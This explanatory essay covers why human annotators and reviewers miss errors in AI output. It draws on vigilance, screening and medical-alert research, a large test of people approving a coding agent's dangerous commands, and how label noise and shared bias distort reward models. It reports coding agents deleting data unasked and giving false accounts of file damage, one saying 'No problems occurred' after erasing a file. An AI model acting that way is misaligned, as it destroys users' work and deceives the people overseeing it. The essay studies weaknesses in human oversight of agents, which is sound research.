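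Changes in the criterion, or how readily people report a target, have a simpler explanation that doesn't involve fatigue. People often begin a watch expecting more targets than there are, and they report fewer as they learn how rare targets are. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 studies that strongly supports this explanation. An annotator who flags less in the second hour may just have learned what the data look like.

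Annotators also usually have longer to look than people watching Mackworth's clock. A double jump is gone in a moment, but a chatbot answer stays on the screen until someone judges it. This should protect annotation, because Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline when the signals persist. People also do better in vigilance tasks when they control the pace, as most annotators do. The laboratory results therefore probably apply best to people who monitor a live stream, and only weakly to those who label text at their own speed. Two large field records, one of three students and one of thousands of crowd workers, give some idea of how labelling changes over longer periods.

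### Ten weeks of labelling tweets

The students in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* were native speakers of Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana. They labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After practising on 65 tweets, they worked through seven batches of 500 between 14 March and 24 May.

Kappa was 0.92 in the first batch and 0.60 in the seventh. With five possible labels, that means any two students agreed on about 94% of tweets at the start and 68% at the end. More than half of the fall came between the fourth batch (0.82) and the fifth (0.64). Kappa for the whole dataset was 0.76, which by convention counts as excellent, so that figure alone would not reveal the decline. Runs of identical labels also grew longer, most clearly in two of the three students.

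The students' speed was a poor warning sign of falling agreement. The typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch. But the biggest speed-up came between the first two batches, when agreement was stable, and agreement fell sharply only after speed had levelled off. The students spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on. Tweet length also made almost no difference to agreement.

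The paper attributes the decline to lower engagement. Fatigue from labelling seems an unlikely cause. At 9 seconds each, 500 tweets take 75 minutes, and the seventh batch was open for a month. The whole project required roughly 10 to 20 hours of labelling from each student over ten weeks. Boredom and pressure from other commitments seem more likely causes. The fifth batch overlapped with the end of a university quarter, when tests and assignments are due, and the last one overlapped with preparations for the end of the semester.

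The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students had labelled a tweet:

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

The paper suggests that people who label at the same time share a context and similar energy levels, while those who label weeks apart have drifted in how they treat borderline cases. It says the students worked independently and the software hid their labels from one another.

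The pattern of times raises a doubt about that. Suppose two people start together, and one takes 10 seconds a tweet while the other takes 12. After 30 tweets they are a minute apart. If the students had worked independently on the same afternoon, many tweets should therefore show gaps of between 1 and 60 minutes. Only 120 do, while 901 show gaps of under a minute. The students seem to have kept pace with each other, which is much easier for people in the same room or on the same call. Hiding the labels wouldn't have stopped them from talking. A kappa of 0.98 is also very high for a task in which, as the paper argues, the line between negative and neutral is often unclear.

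None of this proves that they conferred. If they did, agreement in the early batches was artificially high, because labels were on average less than a day apart in the first two batches and more than 20 days apart in the seventh. The true decline would then be smaller than 32 points. The same doubt applies to the paper's main advice to have annotators finish each batch within a short window, such as 48 hours, or label together in live sessions. If conversation produced the agreement, live sessions would raise kappa without necessarily making the labels more accurate.

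It also suggests having annotators relabel a small fixed set of items at the start of every batch, which avoids this problem. Since the items stay the same, any change in the labels must come from the annotators.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) used a similar check. Two researchers read 1,000 sentences from scientific papers and marked whether the phrase "rather than" annoyed them. Each saw 80 of the sentences a second time, unannounced. One researcher gave the same label on both readings 76% of the time and the other 84%. That is a lot of inconsistency for two motivated experts, and little of it followed a trend.

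One of the two annotators did become easier to annoy, marking 5.6% of the phrases from recent papers in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The annotator did the batches on different days, and the rate was flat within each. A change of standard explains a jump between days more easily than a gradual build-up of fatigue does. Jumps like this would lower agreement between three students working weeks apart, even if all were rested and careful.

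### Nine million crowd labels

In *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), Hata, Krishna and colleagues expected to find fatigue but didn't. They studied about nine million annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers described parts of photographs, wrote questions and answers about photographs, or checked other workers' questions and answers. The busiest 1% of those describing photographs each worked the equivalent of 45 eight-hour days.

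Hata and colleagues focused on people who had completed at least 100 tasks, or five to seven hours of work, and used other workers' majority votes to decide what counted as correct.

| Task | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

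Individual workers' accuracy rose or fell by about three points on average, and these changes nearly cancelled out. The checkers' time per item also fell by about 25%, from 4.5 seconds to 3.4. Accuracy dropped most for image descriptions, where the error rate rose from 2.1% to 3.4%, but this change wasn't statistically significant.

Because workers changed so little, their early work predicted their later work well. For people who had done at least 200 question-writing tasks, Hata and colleagues used average accuracy on the first five tasks to predict accuracy on the last tenth. The predictions were off by 3.4 percentage points on average, compared with 6.9 for predicting the group average for everyone. For a project like this one, selecting workers carefully at the start would probably improve quality more than watching for decline later.

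A follow-up experiment tested whether workers were doing only the minimum needed to get paid. It randomly assigned 1,134 people to a strict or a lenient version of a checking task. The strict version rejected work from anyone who scored below 96% on hidden test questions, and the lenient one set the limit at 70%. Half of the workers could see their score. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, with no significant difference between them.

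The strict limit removed people who couldn't meet it, but it didn't make people more careful. Of the 267 people who could see their score and faced the 96% limit, 200 stopped once they fell below it. In the lenient group with visible scores, almost everyone carried on.

### Why the crowd held steady

The two studies' results may differ because crowd workers stop when they are tired. Hata and colleagues favour this explanation, and it fits the laboratory finding that people do better when they set their own pace. But their analysis didn't compare accuracy before and after breaks, so it can't confirm the explanation. The Setswana students could also choose their hours, and their agreement still fell.

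Drop-out must account for part of the difference. Only a quarter of the people who described images reached 100 tasks, and about one in twenty did in the other two jobs. Those who found the work tiring or dull had presumably left by then. The three students had a fixed quota, and all stayed to the end. Drop-out can't explain everything, because Hata and colleagues compared each worker with their own earlier record. If people had quit as their work got worse, their final tasks should have been noticeably poor.

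Averages over long periods can also hide a decline within a single day. Hata and colleagues plotted each person's accuracy against the percentage of their total work completed. For the busiest image describers, who averaged 5,455 tasks of about four minutes, 1% of that total is more than three and a half hours of work. Someone who was 98% accurate in the first hour of every day and 92% accurate in the fourth would show a flat line at about 95% over several months. The study is good evidence against a steady decline over weeks, but it can't rule out tiredness at the end of a shift.

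Practice also affects judgement within a session. Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou (2018), in *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?*, cite several studies in which labels became more reliable towards the end of a session. In their own study of 44 students, labelling times fell over roughly the first 25 tweets and then stabilised. If annotators are learning and tiring at the same time, accuracy can stay level even when both effects are substantial. A sensible test for fatigue would leave out the warm-up and compare the middle of a session with its end.

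The two studies also measured different kinds of judgement. A description such as "the zebras have stripes" is clearly right or wrong, and other workers can check it. Whether an ironic political tweet is negative or neutral depends on where a reader draws the line, and three readers can start to draw it in different places without becoming careless. Comparing chatbot answers is more like labelling the tweets than describing the zebras, so the crowd study may be too reassuring a guide to RLHF work.

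Crowd workers' writing became more repetitive, a change that accuracy scores did not detect. The share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 82.4% to 78.4% in their image descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% in their questions. About 7% of the describers and 2% of the question writers used stock phrases that would suit almost any picture, and these passed the accuracy check because they were true.

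The evidence suggests that decline over weeks is avoidable and depends heavily on the people and the task. How judgement changes within one annotation shift is less certain, because neither study measured accuracy by time since the last break.

### Time limits, pay and distressing material

Hata and colleagues allowed the crowd workers two and a half hours for tasks that took about four minutes, so that nobody would feel rushed. Their result therefore doesn't apply to workplaces that set a tight limit for each item. A tight limit takes away workers' control over their pace. It also makes judging a chatbot answer more like watching Mackworth's clock, because the item disappears before a distracted reader can return to it. Both changes should make a decline more likely, though this is an inference from the laboratory work.

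Mechanical Turk pays by the task, which rewards speed. The researchers set prices so that workers could earn $6 an hour, and someone who went from 4.5 seconds an item to 3.4 would have earned about a third more per hour. The crowd workers' accuracy still held up, while agreement fell among the students, who earned an hourly wage and gained nothing by rushing. The two groups differed in too many other ways for this to be a test of piece pay. But the crowd workers had a reason to be careful, since poor work could be rejected and the tasks were open only to people with a 95% approval rating. Piece pay without such checks might well produce worse results.

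People in these experiments watched clock hands, judged photographs or read political tweets, so none of the experiments included the strain of distressing material. Even the direction of its effect on labels is hard to predict. Someone who reads threats all day might get used to them and flag fewer, or might become more alert to them and flag more. Hidden repeats could detect either change, but they wouldn't reduce the harm to the annotator. That harm is a reason to limit exposure regardless of its effect on the labels.

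### Breaks, rotation and the order of items

Short breaks can work well in monitoring tasks. In one early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people watched for double jumps on a clock while also responding to flashes of light. Pausing for 30 seconds every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in performance on both tasks. Ten such pauses in 50 minutes of work would take up five minutes. Leaving breaks entirely to the worker is less reliable. Hata and colleagues note from earlier research that people misjudge how long they need to recover and often go back too soon.

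Breast screening is a useful comparison because the readers are experts and mistakes matter. In England, two specialists separately examine each woman's X-rays and decide whether to call her back for more tests. They usually read 30 to 50 women's images without a break, at about two women a minute, according to *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the plan for a trial in the national screening programme. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a mammography study in which readers' ability to detect cancer did not fall with time, even though this kind of work seems likely to produce a vigilance decrement.

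Breaks did affect how often readers called women back. Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012), in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, analysed more than 170,000 cases read by seven people at one centre. The recall rate was 2.3% higher for the first ten cases after a break of over an hour than for the next ten. Other studies, which *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance* summarises, found that readers did better in uninterrupted batches, with fewer false alarms and no fewer cancers found. Readers may need a few cases to readjust after a break, in which case very frequent breaks would add false alarms.

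Rotation between tasks has a similar trade-off. Variety should help if boredom is the problem, and some vigilance experiments found better performance with more varied material. But the first labels on a new task tend to be slow and less reliable. If the warm-up lasts about 25 items, as it did for the students studied by Räbiger and colleagues, someone who switches every 50 items spends half the time warming up. Switching every few hundred items would keep most of the variety with much less warm-up. Returning to a familiar task may also require less warm-up than the first attempt, although Räbiger and colleagues proposed this only as a hypothesis.

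Giving each person the items in a different order takes almost no extra work. When two people judge the same batch in the same order, they reach the last items at the same stage of their session, so two tired people judge any harmful answer near the end. The planned screening trial would have the second reader take the cases in a different order, so that any decline in the readers' performance affects different women. This can raise detection only if readers do miss more as a batch goes on, and the mammography study cited by Hemmerich and colleagues gives reason to doubt that they do. In annotation, shuffling can also keep a gradual change in standards from distorting comparisons. Zamaraeva and colleagues showed each researcher the sentences in a different random order, so such a change would affect old and new papers about equally and leave the comparison between them largely intact.

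## Why reviewers miss rare errors in mostly correct output

Reviewers can get worse over a long session, but even at the start they can miss most of the bad items in a batch, especially when nearly all the items are fine. They come to expect that nothing is wrong, trust a system that is usually right, and stop reading messages that look the same every time. When a reviewer approves a dangerous action after a long run of safe ones, any of these could be the reason, or it could be fatigue.

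In principle, an experiment can separate these four causes by changing one thing at a time:

| Cause | What happens to the reviewer | What should reduce misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low base rate | Expects items to be fine, so needs more evidence to flag one and stops looking sooner | Making bad items more common |
| Automation bias | Accepts a system's output without enough independent checking | Presenting the same item as a person's work |
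| Habituation | Responds to the familiar look of a prompt without reading it | Changing how the prompt looks |
| Fatigue | Becomes less able or willing to make an effort | Rest |

A reliable AI agent creates the first three conditions together. It rarely makes dangerous requests, its users trust it because of its record, and they see many similar prompts in a row. Most of the evidence that separates the causes therefore comes from other fields, mainly visual search and medicine.

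### Rare targets

Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, describes experiments in which volunteers searched pictures of overlapping objects for tools, much as airport screeners search bags for weapons. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one. They missed 16% when one picture in ten contained a tool and 30% when one in a hundred did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*.

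Each picture stayed on the screen until the volunteer moved on. Setting their own pace probably protects annotators from the decline that Mackworth found in people watching a clock, but these volunteers still missed rare targets more often than common ones.

When targets are rare, people seem to adopt a stricter criterion, demanding more evidence before they call something a target, and to stop looking sooner. Both changes are reasonable if the aim is to be right as often as possible. Suppose a warning sign appears in 80% of harmful chatbot answers and 5% of harmless ones. If half of all answers are harmful, an answer with the sign has a 94% chance of being harmful. If only 1% are harmful, the chance falls to 14%, and a reviewer who passes the answer will usually be right. But missing a harmful answer may do far more harm than flagging a harmless one.

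*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which a target was rare, usually present in 2% to 5% of displays, with searches in which about half the displays contained one. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their sensitivity (d′), the ability to distinguish targets from non-targets, showed no reliable change. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners showed no detectable advantage over novices.

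The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8. Shifts were larger in smaller studies, which can happen when journals favour striking results, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

Telling people after every item whether they had been right made the shift larger. Most of this feedback confirmed that nothing had been there, which seems to have strengthened their expectation of finding nothing. In some classification experiments without feedback, people instead widened a category to include more borderline cases as clear examples became rare.

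Annotators and people who approve an agent's commands may therefore shift their standards in different directions. A safety annotator seldom learns whether a label was correct, and so might start flagging milder answers when harmful ones are rare. Someone who approves commands usually sees the work continue without visible harm, which is much like being told "correct" every time. Nobody in these studies reviewed AI output, so this is only an inference.

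Rarity also seems to affect experts doing their normal jobs. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a hospital's breast-screening service. They spread the cases over nine months, so only about 1% of the images the radiologists read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in one session of about three hours, with cancer in half the cases, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed.

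Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because the six radiologists did better in a three-hour test than in the clinic. But in the test they also knew they were in a study, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

A change of criterion alone doesn't explain the published error rates, either. False alarms were 20% in the clinic and 27% in the test. Together with the hit rates, these give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the test. The radiologists may have looked more closely when they knew that half the cases contained cancer. Wolfe suggests that rarity might cause half the errors in real screening, but that is a rough guess based largely on this one experiment.

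A reviewer can also be good at catching common faults and poor at catching rare ones. In a game where players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 kinds appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players caught 27% of these, compared with 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The underlying paper, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), found that detection rose roughly with the logarithm of how often an item appeared.

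Players had also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, which could account for some of the difference. But reviewers also get less practice at recognising rare errors. A programmer who rejects clumsy code every day may have seen an agent try to publish a password only once, or never.

One way to try to reduce misses is to add fake bad items so that bad items seem more common. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested this in a simulated screening task. In its second experiment, people found more targets, but false alarms almost tripled, to 20%. The fake items had made people more willing to report a target, but no better at telling targets from non-targets. That might be a good trade for an AI developer if a false alarm wastes a few seconds and a missed error could delete a database, but it means more interruptions.

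### Trust in a system that is usually right

Wolfe's volunteers had no automated advice and still missed rare tools, so low base rates can cause misses without automation bias. Automation bias is another cause, because reviewers treat the system's output as evidence that nothing is wrong.

A reviewer who knows that an agent nearly always chooses sensible commands may take its choice of a command as a sign that the command is safe. This is reasonable up to a point, but it becomes a bias when the reviewer checks less than the stakes justify. The reviewer may then overlook a problem that the system didn't flag, or follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

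The evidence on people who supervise AI agents is indirect and mixed. *Let the Agent Do It?* is based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 others, all in 2026. In the survey, 31.8% said they paid less attention to an agent after it had worked reliably several times. The paper also cites research in which code changes written partly by AI were merged faster and received fewer recorded comments than changes written by people alone. Both results fit automation bias, but AI-assisted changes may be simpler, and it can be sensible to supervise a proven tool less closely.

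In an eye-tracking study, developers looked longer at code labeled as written by a language model, although they didn't review it more thoroughly overall. This is some evidence against the simple explanation that reviewers pay less attention to code when they think a model wrote it. A better test would give reviewers the same faulty code, randomly labeled "AI" or "human", and count how many in each group found the fault.

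Relying on an agent is especially risky when the reviewer also depends on its account of what it did. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including deletions, overwritten work and leaked passwords. Among the reports that showed how the agent reacted to the damage, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% and gave a false account in another 11%. One agent reported "No problems occurred" immediately after erasing a file. A user who checks the agent's summary instead of the files will miss such errors, however carefully they read.

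### Alerts that doctors stop reading

Habituation is a weakening response to a signal that keeps appearing without consequence. The best field evidence comes from hospitals, where software interrupts doctors with warnings and records how they respond.

Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, followed a single alert at a Singapore hospital from its launch. It appeared when a patient had had a urinary catheter for a long time, and prompted the doctor to remove the catheter or give a reason for keeping it. Over 20 months, 1,152 doctors saw the alert 66,049 times and dismissed it 91.2% of the time. They dismissed 72.5% of all alerts in under three seconds and 13% in under one second, which is hardly enough time to read anything.

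The average response time fell from 5.9 seconds the first time a doctor saw the alert to 2.4 seconds the sixtieth time. Doctors of all ranks, from interns to senior specialists, dismissed alerts at similar speeds.

To measure habit, Wang and colleagues gave each doctor a score, H, that started at zero and changed after every alert:

new H = old H + α × (a − old H)

Here a is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 if they acted on it, and α sets how quickly the habit forms. If α is 0.1, ten dismissals in a row raise H to 0.65, and acting on one alert lowers it only to 0.59. When a doctor's score was one standard deviation higher, their odds of dismissing the next alert were 64% to 81% higher, depending on α. The analysis compared doctors with themselves at different times, so the result doesn't just reflect some doctors dismissing more alerts than others.

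But many of the dismissals may have been correct. A dismissed alert came back each time the doctor opened the patient's record, and the average patient triggered more than 30 alerts. A doctor who had already decided that a patient needed the catheter could dismiss the next 20 unread without making a mistake.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested whether clinicians ignore alerts because they receive too many or because alerts lose their effect when repeated. They used records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York, who received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower likelihood that the clinician would accept any given one. Each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier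 one for the same patient was associated with a further 10% drop.

The number of patients clinicians saw made no difference, so general busyness doesn't seem to have been the cause. Clinicians didn't clearly accept individual reminders less over time either. Only one of six new reminders showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a decline. Acceptance of that reminder, which was for flu vaccination, probably fell because many patients had already been vaccinated by late in the season. However, six reminders is a small sample, and these clinicians were already getting thousands of reminders a year.

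The two studies are consistent if people learn to ignore repeats that contain no new information. In the New York records, clinicians who had overridden a reminder the first time overrode 88% of its repeats for the same patient. That habit is more dangerous with an AI agent. A second catheter alert for the same patient usually contains the same message, but an agent's approval box may contain a new command each time, even though the box looks familiar.

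People who dismiss alerts automatically may not feel tired. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Many recognised an alert from its title, colour or layout and dismissed it with so little effort that they didn't feel "fatigued". Others felt worn down by alerts that took a lot of effort to understand. A workload questionnaire such as the NASA-TLX would probably detect that strain but could give a reassuringly low score when doctors dismiss alerts automatically.

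Some of the doctors had started reading alerts properly again after making a mistake or changing roles, but they were likely to stop once nothing had gone wrong for a while.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

In August 2026, when Anthropic made automated checking the default in Claude Code, it published the largest test of whether people catch a dangerous request from an AI agent. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in a test environment and approved or rejected the agent's requests as they went. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned their approvals.

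The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic's figures for the overlap give the full breakdown:

| | Tester rejected it | Tester approved it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's catch rate stayed flat.

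The steep fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% explains few of the misses, because fresh testers already missed about 83% of the commands. If every tester had done as well as those early in a session, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, preventing only 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%. So breaks and shorter sessions could make only a small difference to a process like this one.

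Even that small part may not be fatigue. Someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts has learned that the prompts are usually harmless and has become used to the box, and rest would not undo either. Anthropic also doesn't say that it assigned session lengths at random. If testers who approved everything quickly got through more prompts, the group that reached 50 would have contained more careless people from the start.

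It is less clear why the fresh testers did so badly. Many probably didn't read the prompt. A group that read about one prompt in seven and judged those perfectly would catch roughly 14% of the dangerous commands. But Anthropic doesn't give the rate at which testers rejected safe commands, so we can't calculate d′ or distinguish testers who didn't read from those who read but didn't recognise the danger. Not reading is the likelier explanation because the commands were clearly dangerous.

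Together, the testers and the automated check would have stopped 943 commands, which raises detection only from 89.0% for the check alone to 89.6%. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the check allowed, but would have caught about 17 if they had spotted these at the same rate as the rest. The same commands may have been hard for both people and the check to detect, so a second reviewer of this kind gives less protection than the separate detection rates suggest. This result applies to people who review every request, and someone who saw only a few suspicious ones might do much better.

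The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a deleted file and perhaps a reason to finish quickly. Developers protecting their own work might be more careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic was also studying its own product when it wanted users to switch to that product. It chose the dangerous commands, and a different set could have changed both detection rates.

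These limits make 13.6% a poor estimate for developers in general. But only a very large error would reverse the comparison with 89%, and other research also found that people approve too much. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. They explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done.

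Anthropic's data from real use also favour the automated check. A model graded the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety system had flagged. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent had done something seriously harmful that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. The figure for flagged sessions with the automated check was 2.4%. Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved people's own work. But users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for riskier jobs.

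### What a 97% approval rate can show

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that many click through by reflex. The approval rate alone can't show this. Suppose two users each approve 97% of an agent's 1,000 requests, five of which are dangerous. The careful user rejects all five, along with 25 safe requests that don't suit the project. The careless user rejects 30 safe requests and approves all five dangerous ones.

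A developer can't tell these users apart without knowing which requests were dangerous. The experimenters knew because they had planted a bad command, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms.

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. This shows that users are willing to say no to the agent and suggests that they engage more with plans, which describe the work as a whole and come up less often than requests to run single commands.

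But plans may deserve rejection more often. A safe plan can still solve the wrong problem, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for a better one. So the gap between 39% and 3% could exist even if people read both kinds of request with equal care.

Users' settings are better evidence that many have stopped reviewing commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule to let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% have rules that let a program such as Python run whatever code the agent gives it, which is nearly as broad. Sixty-two percent had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks turned off.

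Someone who writes a rule like this approves future commands without knowing what they will be. That can be sensible on a machine with nothing valuable on it. The 97% figure covers only the prompts that still appear, not the commands users approved in advance.

### Too many prompts, with too little information

The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described many of the same habits. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" once the requests became familiar. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

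Time pressure was part of the reason. An interviewee with three hours to deliver a piece of work said they wouldn't read any of the agent's output and would only test whether it ran.

People also said they saved their attention for requests that seemed to matter. In the survey, 76.6% said they were more careful with requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% with unexpected requests. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but Anthropic's testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. The survey respondents were different people describing their own work, and they may be more careful than the testers. They may also overestimate how much they read, since someone who clicks without reading has little chance to notice what they missed.

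Selective attention works only if dangerous requests look dangerous, and many don't. Zhong and colleagues judged that problems with user review had contributed to what happened in 105 of the 290 reports they collected. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the agent did ask, but its prompt lacked the information the user needed to decide well. Some reports involved both.

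People chose to make these reports public, mostly on the software site GitHub. The reports can't show how often agents damage files or how often a prompt prevents it, because a user who rejects a bad command has little reason to write about it. A language model also did much of the labelling, although the researchers checked its work. The reports are more useful for showing how review fails.

For example, a reviewer may be asked to approve "python3 setup.py", a routine command for installing software. The prompt shows only the script's name, and the script can contain any code. Even a rested, suspicious reviewer who reads the whole prompt cannot tell a harmless installation from one that steals passwords without opening the file.

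## What poor labels do to the trained model

A reviewer who approves a bad command lets one bad action through, but when an annotator picks the worse of two chatbot answers, the effect depends on the thousands of labels from other annotators. Random mistakes mostly cancel out, so their main cost is money. If many annotators make mistakes in the same direction, the model learns them.

### How comparisons become scores

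Most reward models predict a preference from two scores using the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, and a one-point lead means a 73% preference. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C equally often, A is two points above C, and the model predicts that people will prefer A to C 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. The model can therefore score many answers from a limited number of comparisons, but a mistake about one pair also affects its predictions about others.

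Lambert points out in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that this one number combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length with the effects of the annotator's psychology and the design of the screen.

### The cost of random mistakes

Suppose annotators record the opposite of their real preference in a random fraction ε of comparisons. If a share p of people really prefer A, the recorded share is:

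(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

When 10% of labels are reversed, an answer that people prefer 73% of the time appears to be preferred 68% of the time, and a preference of 88% appears as 80%. The corresponding gaps in reward shrink from one point to about 0.8 and from two points to 1.4. The better answer still gets the higher reward, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. An annotator who clicks at random on 20% of pairs does the same damage as one who reverses 10%, because half of the random clicks are right by luck.

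Smaller gaps take more labels to detect. Suppose polite answers beat blunt ones in 55% of comparisons. A developer needs about 400 comparisons to be reasonably sure that the true figure isn't 50%, if "reasonably sure" means a lead of two standard errors. Errors shrink the five-point lead by a factor of 1 − 2ε. The number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the lead, so it rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)²:

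| Random errors | Recorded preference | Comparisons needed | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55% | 400 | – |
| 10% | 54% | 625 | 1.6 times |
| 25% | 52.5% | 1,600 | 4 times |
| 40% | 51% | 10,000 | 25 times |

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If independent random mistakes caused every disagreement, each contractor got about 16% of their labels wrong, and OpenAI needed 2.2 times as many labels as it would have with perfect annotators. The real rate of random mistakes was probably lower, since some of the disagreement must have come from differences in taste.

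The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much fatigue reduces the value of labels. If an annotator's random errors rise from 10% in the morning to 15% in the afternoon, 100 afternoon labels are worth about as much as 77 morning ones. At a dollar or more per label, that is a real loss, but the developer would lose more by discarding the afternoon labels.

### Majority votes

If three annotators judge the same pair and each has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are:

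3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

Voting therefore halves the error rate to about 10% but triples the price, which is often not worth it for training a reward model. By the formula above, one voted label carries 63% as much information as a perfect label, while single labels on three different pairs carry 36% each, or 108% in total. Voting makes more sense for a test set, where each answer needs to be right.

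The calculation also assumes that the annotators' mistakes are independent. Suppose annotators mislabel 10% of items when fresh and 30% when tired, and all three are tired for the same half of the batch. Each still averages 20%, but the majority is now wrong 12% of the time. Showing the items to each annotator in a different order would prevent most of that small increase in error.

Mistakes from shared shortcuts do more damage than independent ones. Suppose each annotator is wrong on 20% of pairs, and half of those mistakes are shared because all three choose a long, wrong answer over a short, correct one. The majority label is then wrong on about 13% of pairs, and adding annotators cannot bring this below 10%. Agreement checks would miss the shared mistakes because the annotators are unanimous.

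### Biases that annotators share

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves that votes alone can't separate a bias that all annotators share from real quality. Suppose long answers win as often as a one-point advantage in reward would predict. Length might really add a point of quality, or it might add nothing and every annotator might have a one-point bias towards it. Both explanations predict the same votes on every pair, so collecting more votes from the same people can't show which is right.

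Developers can use votes to see how annotators differ, for example that one favours long answers more than the others do. But to find the level of bias the annotators share, developers need outside information, such as judgements from people known to be unbiased.

Training can enlarge a bias in the labels. The reinforcement-learning stage usually includes a penalty of strength λ for moving the language model away from its starting behaviour. If training reaches the optimum, an extra reward of Δr multiplies the odds of giving the favoured answer by e^(Δr/λ). Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that a bias that makes annotators choose one answer 53% of the time instead of 50% adds about 0.12 to the reward gap. With an illustrative λ of 0.1, the odds more than triple, so a model that initially gave the two answers equally often would give the favoured one 77% of the time.

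Ferrara and colleagues added a signature to the end of each answer and gave 60 simulated annotators an average bias towards women's names, strong enough that answers signed with a woman's name won about 73% of otherwise equal comparisons. They then trained language models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The models signed with women's names about half the time before training and about 96% of the time afterwards.

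They also used real judgements from MultiPref, a public dataset in which four of 227 annotators judged each pair. Answers at least one and a half times as long as the other answer in the pair won about 73% of the time. After DPO, a small model's answers were 33% longer and a larger model's were 22% longer. Answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text, won about as often as long ones. But training barely changed how often the models used Markdown, so a strong bias in the labels doesn't always produce an equally strong one in the model.

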